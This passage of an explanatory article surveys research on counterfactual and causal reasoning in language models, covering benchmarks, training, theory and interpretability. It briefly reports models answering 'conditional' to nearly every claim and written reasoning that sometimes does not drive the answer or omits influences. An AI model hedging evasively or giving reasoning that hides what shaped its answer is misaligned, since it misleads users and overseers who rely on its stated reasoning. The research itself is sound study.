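| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.3% | 32.8% | 37.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 25.6% | 32.9% | 41.7% | 4.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.6% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 46.9% |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 54.9% | 73.0% | 41.3% | 58.5% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 76.2% | 90.2% | 42.3% | 74.4% |

A loop repeats some steps until a condition is met, so a model must track many intermediate results. Models without special training in reasoning mostly scored below 10 per cent on the counterfactual questions with loops, but some scored above 70 per cent when they were given r. Vashishtha and colleagues report that the accuracy of strong models such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet was 25 to 40 per cent lower on the counterfactual questions than on the interventional ones.

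Accuracy falls similarly on word problems like Ravi's. GPT-4o solved 93.1 per cent of them when the problem stated the hidden amount and 68.6 per cent when it did not. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 95.1 to 82.2 per cent, and Qwen2.5 72B from 79.7 to 73.1 per cent.

These comparisons are much fairer than the early tests, because both versions of a question use the same program or story. But part of the fall in scores may come from the extra calculation. Even with the right method, a model must still work backwards to r, perhaps find several values, and run the program again for each. The sample question with three hidden numbers also doesn't say which values they can take, so it may be unclear how many answers to list. That could explain some of o4-mini's low score on those questions.

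A model that could run code could try every value of r in a few lines, so calculation would no longer be much of an obstacle. It would still have to use the original result to limit the possible values of r.

### What training can improve

Vashishtha and colleagues then trained the three smallest Qwen models only on programs with simple if-then rules. In supervised training, a model learned to imitate worked solutions from a stronger reasoning model. In reinforcement learning, it attempted each problem many times, and the training reinforced attempts that ended with exactly the right answers.

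| Model | Simple if-then rules | Longer if-then rules | Three hidden numbers | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, before training | 5.3% | 12.8% | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| After supervised training | 44.4% | 32.0% | 20.7% | 2.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 20.2% | 39.6% | 25.2% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 13.9% | 28.2% | 17.9% | 3.3% |
| After supervised training | 59.0% | 41.7% | 23.3% | 2.1% |
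| After reinforcement learning | 67.8% | 58.3% | 36.3% | 8.1% |

Supervised training helped most with the kind of program the models had practised on. For the smallest model, it worked better on those programs than reinforcement learning did. The researchers say supervised training lowered accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of problems, but the only fall in their code scores was a small one, for the two larger models on loops. It did not improve results on word problems like Ravi's. Reinforcement learning improved results on every kind of program and on the word problems, although the models had practised only on code.

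This is good evidence that a model can learn something more general than a format for answering. Still, after reinforcement learning, the 7B model answered fewer than one in ten loop questions correctly. The researchers had o4-mini grade the plan and the calculations in each written solution separately. Reinforcement learning produced the best plans, but calculation errors became common on loops and on programs with three hidden numbers.

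The planning grades are questionable. Larger Qwen models calculated better than smaller ones but did not get consistently better grades for their plans. The researchers take this as a sign that size does little to improve abduction. But they told o4-mini to give the lowest grade to any solution that starts by trying every possible value of r. This may be slow, but it is a valid way to infer r if the model keeps only the values that fit the original result. Two other faults they describe are more serious: assuming a value for r when the problem looks too hard, and getting lost in unnecessary cases.

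### Premises that contradict what a model has learned

A counterfactual about the real world often conflicts with facts a model has learned, unlike the rules of an invented program. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer "Italy", a model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the tower is in Paris.

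Yamin and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a premise and asked a yes-or-no question about whether one event causes another. When the premise repeated common knowledge, such as that heavy rain causes flooding, the models were right at least 90 per cent of the time. When it added something new, they were right 60 to 75 per cent of the time. One such premise was that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, and the question was whether rain improves his health. When the premise contradicted common knowledge, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. GPT-5 did badly on these questions even though it reasoned before answering, but it was nearly perfect at ignoring irrelevant premises.

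Some of the contradictory questions seem unfair. One question is whether heavy rain would help cacti grow if it made deserts expand. Yamin and colleagues expect "yes", because deserts are good for cacti. But the premise doesn't specify what else about rain has changed, so someone could reasonably answer that it would drown the cacti. No complete causal model determines the answer, and there is no hidden factor to infer. The low scores still show that models are unreliable with such premises, but they may exaggerate how often the models are wrong.

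Training GPT-4o on 160 examples raised its accuracy to about 90 per cent when the premise added something new, but barely helped when the premise contradicted common knowledge. To study this without the ambiguity of real facts, Yamin and colleagues trained small transformers on invented facts, then on counterfactual questions about those facts. The models soon learned to repeat whatever name appeared in the premise, which was right for questions like the one about the Eiffel Tower but wrong when the premise was irrelevant. When the researchers instead mixed counterfactual questions into the original training, accuracy approached 100 per cent, so small transformers can learn to use a premise only when it is relevant.

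A model told that Ana becomes more determined to leave when she is calm may still predict that she will sleep on it and change her mind, because that is how such stories usually end.

### High scores in 2026

Recent models do very well on CLadder, but Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, doubt that this reflects causal reasoning. They generated 9,866 new questions with CLadder's own program. For comparison, they trained a random forest, a simple statistical method that combines many small decision trees, on superficial clues such as the length of a question or which of two numbers is larger. These are some of the scores they published in October 2026, where "deterministic counterfactuals" are questions with fixed rules, like the one about the sprinkler:

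| Method | All questions | Deterministic counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8% | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.2, answering directly | 76.3% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning first | 91.7% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5, answering directly | 81.4% | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning first | 94.7% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, answering directly | 84.4% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning first | 93.5% | 93.4% |

The random forest does so well because CLadder's questions follow patterns. For example, many questions about the average effect of a treatment can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question is about an increase or a decrease. Copies of CLadder are widely available online, so current models may have learned such patterns in training. Generating new questions doesn't prevent models from using these patterns, because the new questions follow them too.

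Clarke and colleagues also removed the background conditions and the causal diagram from the questions, which lowered five models' accuracy by at most 4.2 percentage points. When they removed some or all of the probabilities, making the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100 per cent to about zero.

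These results show that a high CLadder score is weak evidence of causal reasoning, but not that the models never reason causally. A person who could do the full calculation might also guess well from common sense when the numbers are missing. On deterministic counterfactuals, the random forest was no better than chance, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 93 per cent when they reasoned first, so the superficial clues it used can't explain their scores. Reasoning through the stated rules seems a more likely explanation, but if most of these questions resemble the one about the sprinkler, they don't test abduction.

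*CounterBench* (2025) also tests counterfactual reasoning, using abstract names for its variables. Clarke and colleagues found that every OpenAI model they tried scored between 48.6 and 52.2 per cent on it, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol when they reasoned before answering. They conclude that success on CLadder doesn't carry over to similar questions. But it is odd that models that can follow CLadder's rules do no better than chance here. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1 per cent on CounterBench, so superficial clues work there too. The instruction to answer in one word may have caused some of the difficulty. Checking whether people trained in causal inference agree with CounterBench's answers would help show whether the models' reasoning is to blame for the rest.

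### When nobody supplies the causal model

Questions about the real world usually don't state or clearly imply the rules of the system, as the fair questions above do. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, asked six models 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become common. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. The most common fault in weak answers was a missing step between a cause and its supposed effect. Another model, GPT-5.4, graded the answers for coherence and coverage, and its scores correlated at 0.83 with people's. This is a reasonable way to judge an explanation, but it can't establish whether the answer is correct, because nobody knows what a world without smartphones would have been like.

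A model can also avoid mistakes by giving noncommittal answers. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified 100 counterfactual claims as valid, invalid or conditional on missing information. It chose "conditional" 92 per cent of the time and correctly rejected only 20 per cent of the invalid claims, compared with 75 per cent for the older GPT-4 Turbo. "It depends" is often the right answer about someone like Ana, but we learn little from it if a model gives that answer to almost every question.

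Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, propose a consistency check that needs no list of correct answers, and report that using it to select among a model's answers improves results. Such a check could expose careless reasoning about Ana, but it could not confirm that the model's assumptions about her were right, since "same ranking" and "reversed ranking" are both consistent accounts of her firm.

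If we give a model the firm's resignation rates and state which ranking holds, it should get the answers we calculated for Ana, 0.5 for "same ranking" and 0.25 for "reversed ranking". A model could write out all three of Pearl's steps correctly in both cases and still be wrong about the real Ana, because its answer would then depend on its own assumptions about what led her to resign and how much of that would remain if she were calm. A further test would be to give the model the same rates without any ranking. The best answer would then be the whole range from 0.25 to 0.5, and a model that confidently gave a single number would have added an assumption of its own.

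## Do transformers carry out counterfactual inference internally?

A language model that answers 0.5 for "same ranking" and 0.25 for "reversed ranking" may have inferred Ana's background factors and rerun her afternoon, or it may have reached the same numbers in another way. To find out which, researchers can study how the model computes its answers, or try to prove what any system that gives such answers must have learned.

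### What "carry out" could mean

Suppose that every employee at a firm asks for a bonus, in thousands of euros, equal to twice her anger on a scale from 0 to 10 plus a personal amount that is the same in every mood. Ana's anger is 6 and she asks for 15, so her personal amount is 15 − 12 = 3. If her anger had been 1, she would have asked for 2 + 3 = 5. Someone who claims that a transformer carries out this inference could mean any of the following:

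- *Right answers*: it gives 5 for Ana, and the correct figure for employees and firms that did not appear in its training data.
- *An internal quantity*: while it processes Ana's case, some of its *activations*, the numbers a network computes for a particular input, represent her personal amount of 3.
- *A computation that uses the quantity*: if a researcher changes those activations so that they represent 4, the transformer answers 6.

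These claims are ordered from weakest to strongest. A transformer could answer correctly without computing the 3, because a request falls by 2 for each point of anger and 15 − 2 × 5 is also 5. This shortcut is valid, so a transformer that doesn't compute the 3 may still be reasoning correctly.

Researchers often look for an internal quantity by training a *probe*, a small separate model that predicts the quantity from the transformer's activations. But the probe might do part of the inference itself, and the transformer might not use the quantity to produce its answer. Changing the activations is a better test because it shows whether the answer depends on them.

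### The argument that models only recite

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue that language models are not causal and that their correct answers repeat causal knowledge from their training text. For example, a scientist can work out from measurements that temperature falls with altitude, while a language model can learn this from an encyclopedia article. It learns false statements in the same way, which would explain why only some of its causal answers are right.

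They describe such text as the product of a "meta" causal model, whose ordinary observations include facts about interventions in another system. For instance, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates, probably because wealth increases both. If enough texts explain that chocolate does not produce laureates, a language model can correctly answer whether eating more chocolate would produce more of them just by learning which words go together.

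They conjecture that a language model answers causal questions correctly only because the facts were in its training data and repeating them reduced the training error. To prove this, they would have to identify where the facts came from and show that the correct answers were also the best ones for the training objective. They consider this infeasible or at least extremely difficult, so they tested only how well models answer.

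One set of 20 questions asked, for example, whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 answered 45 per cent correctly without worked examples and all of them correctly after seeing a few. Another model, OPT, improved from 20 to 80 per cent with examples, but always answering "yes" would have scored 75 per cent. GPT-4 answered every question correctly without examples, although an earlier version of the paper was already online when OpenAI trained the model.

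In a further test, some of the causes had invented names, such as "Quab" and "Blaong". GPT-4 got all six of these questions right without worked examples. Ordinary text contains no facts about quabs, so GPT-4 must have applied a general pattern about chains of causes. If that pattern counts as a causal fact recited from text, then "reciting" includes applying a learned rule to a new case, which is much of what people do when they reason. By the standard of Vashishtha and colleagues, these questions can't show whether a model performs abduction, because they have no hidden factor to infer.

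### The argument from the causal hierarchy

A more general argument is based on the causal hierarchy theorem, under which observations alone are almost never enough to answer questions about interventions or counterfactuals. Pearl has argued that a system that only optimises a property of observed data, whatever the property, therefore stays at association, the lowest level of the causal ladder.

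Zečević and colleagues point out a loophole in that the causal assumptions the theorem requires can appear in the data. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) similarly points out that the results of an experiment are still experimental evidence for someone who only reads about them. Text on the internet describes many interventions, from drug trials to attempts to fix a computer program, often with an explanation of the result.

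This reply shows at most that a language model can reach the middle level of the ladder, because no experiment reveals what Ana would have done if she had been calm. However, text also contains worked counterfactual problems about games, machines and programs whose rules are known. A language model could learn Pearl's three steps from these problems and apply them to any causal model described in a prompt.

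The theorem limits what we can learn about a system's equations from data. It doesn't rule out a network calculating with the equations once it has them. So we have strong reason to doubt that a transformer could learn from staff records which ranking holds at Ana's firm, but the theorem is little help in working out what the transformer computes when the prompt states the ranking.

### The appearance of abduction

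Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that language models only appear to perform abduction. They use the word in the philosopher Charles Peirce's older sense of inferring a likely cause from an effect, such as concluding from a wet lawn that it rained. In one of their examples, a user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning, and the model lists a weak battery and thick engine oil, then selects the battery. A mechanic might give the same answer, but in their view the model is only producing the kind of sentences that usually follow such a question. They add that models tend to offer an explanation even when they have too little information, and do not check it against the world.

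This argument is conceptual and illustrated with invented dialogues. It relies heavily on the fact that models learn to predict the next token, but one way a network could become good at that might be to infer causes. Floridi and colleagues accept that a Bayesian network in effect performs abduction when it calculates the most probable explanation of a patient's symptoms. A statistical method can therefore perform abduction, and we need experiments to find out whether transformers do.

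Pearl's abduction is also narrower than Peirce's. It takes a causal model as given and only updates the probabilities of the background factors, so a system that is bad at thinking of new explanations might still do it well.

Floridi and colleagues also expect models to fail when a problem departs from familiar patterns. GPT-4o's results only partly support this, because it did worse on the word problems with a hidden fee but still solved most of them.

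### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a system can learn a causal strategy just by imitating recordings. Each recording involved five variables, A to E, and the causal links between them varied across recordings. An expert changed each variable to see what happened, then used the results to raise a chosen variable as much as possible. D did not affect E in any recording, even indirectly.

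In the hardest test, changing D was the best way to raise E. The agent, which used a transformer as its memory, could now run its own experiments. It found the new link and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simple rules, such as repeating whatever change had given the highest value so far.

Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, also played a game in which one undisclosed property of an object (colour, shape or texture) determined which choice earned a reward. The prompt contained four example games in which only two of these properties mattered. Chinchilla could then play games in which the third mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

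These results count against the claim that a system trained on recordings can only repeat the causal links it has seen. Both systems answered new cases correctly, but the questions were about interventions rather than counterfactuals. The systems also had to run their own experiments during the test, and nobody can run experiments on Ana's afternoon.

### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that if any agent keeps making good decisions across a large enough set of changes to its environment, a causal Bayesian network of that environment can be reconstructed from its decisions. Better decisions allow a more accurate reconstruction.

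The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose that an agent books temporary staff whenever it expects more than 45 per cent of employees to resign. We tell it that an intervention will make everyone calm with probability s and angry otherwise. We already know that 60 per cent resign when angry, and we call the unknown rate for calm employees c. As we raise s, the agent stops booking at s = 0.5. If it is choosing well, the expected rate at that point must be 45 per cent:

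0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × c = 0.45, so c = 0.3.

We have learned, just by watching an agent book temporary staff, how many people would resign if they were calm. With enough different interventions, Richens and Everitt can recover every variable that affects the agent's success and the causal links between those variables.

The theorem's main condition is that the agent must choose well under interventions on every variable in the environment, including mixtures of interventions. The best decision must depend on how the environment works, and the decision must not change the variables that determine success. For example, the agent's bookings must not affect who resigns. The theorem also excludes a few finely balanced environments. The language models that exaggerated the effects of experiments on people by a factor of about five clearly do not meet the main condition for human behaviour.

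Even an agent that met every condition would have learned only a causal Bayesian network. The network for Ana's firm is consistent with any answer about her between 0.25 and 0.5.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents that can pursue many different goals in one environment. The environment has fixed rules and a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Goals have up to n steps, with n greater than 1. For example, a robot may have to either repair a machine in several steps or find an engineer. If it usually chooses well, its choice shows which option is more likely to succeed, and many such choices reveal the probabilities in the environment's rules.

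If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular state, the error in the reconstructed probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible success rate. For P = 0.5, an agent that always does as well as possible on goals of up to 51 steps gives an error of at most 0.1. An agent with only half the best possible success rate must handle goals of up to 101 steps for the same accuracy. Agents that care only about the very next state are exempt, because they can make perfect choices without revealing any of these probabilities.

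This proof shows that the agent's choices encode a model of the environment. As Richens and colleagues point out, it does not show that the agent uses such a model to plan. Similarly, a list of the best chess move in every position would contain a lot of information about chess, but someone could follow the list without working out any of the moves. The theorem therefore concerns what an outsider can learn from the agent's choices, and it does not identify a quantity inside the agent.

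Counterfactuals again need further assumptions. The 2025 theorem also does not establish what an agent would have to learn about variables it cannot see, such as Ana's background factors. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the result to environments the agent can only partly observe.

### Transformers trained on counterfactuals

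Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, studied the question more directly by training small transformers on a task that cannot be solved reliably without using the original outcome. Every problem follows the rule

y = βx + u,

where β is the effect of x on y, and u is noise, the background factor. The prompt lists up to 50 pairs of x and y. All the pairs in a prompt share the same β, but each has its own u. The prompt then gives the number of one pair and a new value of x, and the transformer must predict what y would have been for that pair.

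Ana's bonus fits this task. The list would contain the anger and bonus requests of many employees, from which the transformer could estimate that β is 2. The prompt would then point to Ana's pair, (6, 15), and give a new anger of 1. The correct answer combines the estimate of β with the two numbers from her pair:

new y = 15 + 2 × (1 − 6) = 5.

In general, new y = old y + β × (new x − old x). The transformer has to estimate β from the whole list, find the right pair, bring its values to the end of the prompt and combine them. Miller and colleagues describe this as inferring the noise and copying it to the new case. β and the typical size of the noise vary between prompts, so memorising one rule does not help.

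The transformer learned to do this well on new prompts, and its predictions improved as the list grew longer. Three kinds of recurrent network, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, also learned the task, so the ability is not unique to transformers. The transformer needed the fewest pairs to become accurate, but with at least 17 pairs it was not significantly better than two of the recurrent networks.

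#### Attention, depth and variety

Each layer of a transformer normally contains attention, which moves information between tokens, and a small network that processes each token separately. When Miller and colleagues removed attention, the average squared error stayed at about 169, the same as always predicting the average answer would give. Models with attention but without the small networks learned the task but were less accurate than the full transformer.

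Attention is necessary for this task, as it is for any task that depends on earlier tokens, because without it the last token's calculation has no access to Ana's pair. The experiment doesn't show whether attention computes u, copies x and y for a later step, or does something else.

The number of layers also mattered. Each layer can contain several attention operations, called *heads*, that run side by side. With eight heads in total, models did better when the heads were spread over more layers. A model with all eight in one layer was no more accurate with 50 pairs than with one, which suggests that it could not learn β from the list. These results fit a calculation in several steps, in which later layers use the output of earlier ones.

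The training data also had to be varied. Miller and colleagues measured variety by the *effective support size*, e^H, where H is the entropy of the parameter that determines β and the noise. If the parameter takes ten values equally often, the effective support size is 10, but if one of the ten accounts for nearly all the data, it is close to 1. Errors fell as this number rose, and a value of around 10 was enough for good results. Models trained on varied data also handled test data from a different distribution.

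#### Other rules, and what the answers show

The transformers also learned some curved rules and a rule in which the noise multiplies the effect of x. Their squared errors were between about 1 and 6 per cent of the variation in the answers. When the noise multiplies the effect, the answer is old y × new x / old x, so the model does not need to estimate β. In all these cases, u can be calculated exactly from the rule, x and y, which is not possible for Ana's yes-or-no decision to resign.

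A harder task used a simulation of predators and prey with random shocks. Given one history of the two populations and a different starting point, the model had to produce the history that would have followed with the same shocks. Transformers and recurrent networks both did this reasonably well, and a simple recurrent network had the lowest error.

This is good evidence that the models can correctly answer new questions that are truly counterfactual. The results on attention and depth also show which parts of the network the task requires. But low error does not show whether the transformer represents u, because the calculation 15 + 2 × (1 − 6) gives the right answer without it. The researchers also trained the models on millions of correct counterfactual answers, which they could calculate because their own program had generated the noise. Nobody could supply such answers for employees,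 and the ordinary text used to train a language model contains far fewer of them.

### Changing the activations

An *interchange intervention* tests whether a network uses an internal quantity in the way a causal model specifies. Suppose another employee, Ben, has a personal amount of 8. We run the transformer on both cases, then replace the activations that we think represent Ana's personal amount with the corresponding activations from Ben's run. If we are right, the answer for a calm Ana should change from 5 to 2 + 8 = 10. If the answers change as predicted for many such pairs, the network very probably uses that quantity.

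Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced this method in 2021. In 2023, Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues applied a version of it to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model, as the model judged whether a price lay between two limits. They found activations that represented whether the price was above the lower limit and whether it was below the upper one. When they changed these activations, the answers changed largely as predicted by a simple causal model with those two variables.

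A transformer trained on the board game Othello provides similar evidence. It learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without seeing a board. Richens and Everitt describe how researchers found a representation of the board in its activations and changed it. The predicted moves then fitted the altered board, even when that board could not have come up in training. The network had therefore inferred the state of the board from the moves and used it to make predictions.

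In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found activations that represented Texas, although the prompt did not mention it. When they replaced these with activations for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

All three experiments show computations that use an internal quantity, but none of those quantities is a background factor that the network infers from an outcome and then holds fixed while something else changes. A transformer that can do these computations might well be able to infer such a factor and hold it fixed, but the experiments do not show this.

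Richens and colleagues warn that such tests can become circular. If researchers assume that a network will respond sensibly to changes in its internal model, they have already assumed that it has a causal model. This is less of a worry when the causal model makes a specific prediction that could fail, such as the 10 for Ana.

Abduction remained a gap in this research as of 2026. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of abductive reasoning in language models, calls understanding how models' components perform abduction a critical frontier. It proposes finding the components that are active specifically during abduction, comparing them with those used in deduction, and then switching them off or strengthening them. A useful experiment for counterfactuals would apply this method to a transformer trained on the task with β and u, where the researcher knows the correct u for every prompt.

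Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, intervene on the activations of two models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. They keep a written response fixed and study how adding a suggestion to the prompt would change the model's probabilities for each next token. They then train a module to edit the activations so that the model behaves as if it had received the other prompt. This can help find where the suggestion affects the model. But the counterfactual is about the model's own behaviour, and the researchers, not the model, infer it.

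### One pass or written reasoning

A transformer computes each token in one *forward pass* through its layers. If it has to answer at once, the activations of those layers must hold every intermediate result. The experiments by Miller and colleagues on the task with β and u and the changes to the Othello board both concern this kind of calculation.

A model that reasons in writing can instead write "Ana's personal amount is 3" and use that sentence in later passes. Anyone can then read the inferred background factor in the text. When a model solves one of Vashishtha and colleagues' programs by listing the hidden values that fit and rerunning the program with each, the model and its text together carry out Pearl's three steps. This is true whether or not a single forward pass could do the same.

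However, the written reasoning may not determine the answer. We can test this by editing the text, which is much easier than editing activations. In the problem about Ravi's catering trays, a model might write that the hidden fee is $0.50 per tray and conclude that 11 trays would cost $648.78. If we change the fee in its reasoning to $0.60 and let it continue from there, it should answer $649.88 if the answer depends on the text. If it still answers $648.78, it may have worked out the answer separately or corrected our change.

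Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic ran this kind of test in 2023 by adding mistakes to models' written reasoning. The share of final answers that changed varied widely between tasks. Models sometimes relied heavily on their written reasoning and sometimes almost ignored it. Written reasoning can also leave out something that influenced the model. Im and colleagues study suggestions that affect a model's reasoning but are never acknowledged in the text.

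Zečević and colleagues point out that when worked examples in the prompt improve a model's answers, we can't tell whether the model understands the task or copies the steps it was shown. Copying may be enough for a calculation like Ana's bonus, where the steps are always the same, but it is less likely to be enough when the model has to decide which background factors matter.

Suppose we ask a model whether Ana would have resigned if she had been calm, and it writes that she probably had enough savings to leave. We could change that sentence to say that she had none, let the model continue, and repeat this several times to allow for chance. If its answers stay the same, the sentence about savings probably had little effect on them. If they change, they depend on an assumption about her savings, which we can check by asking Ana.
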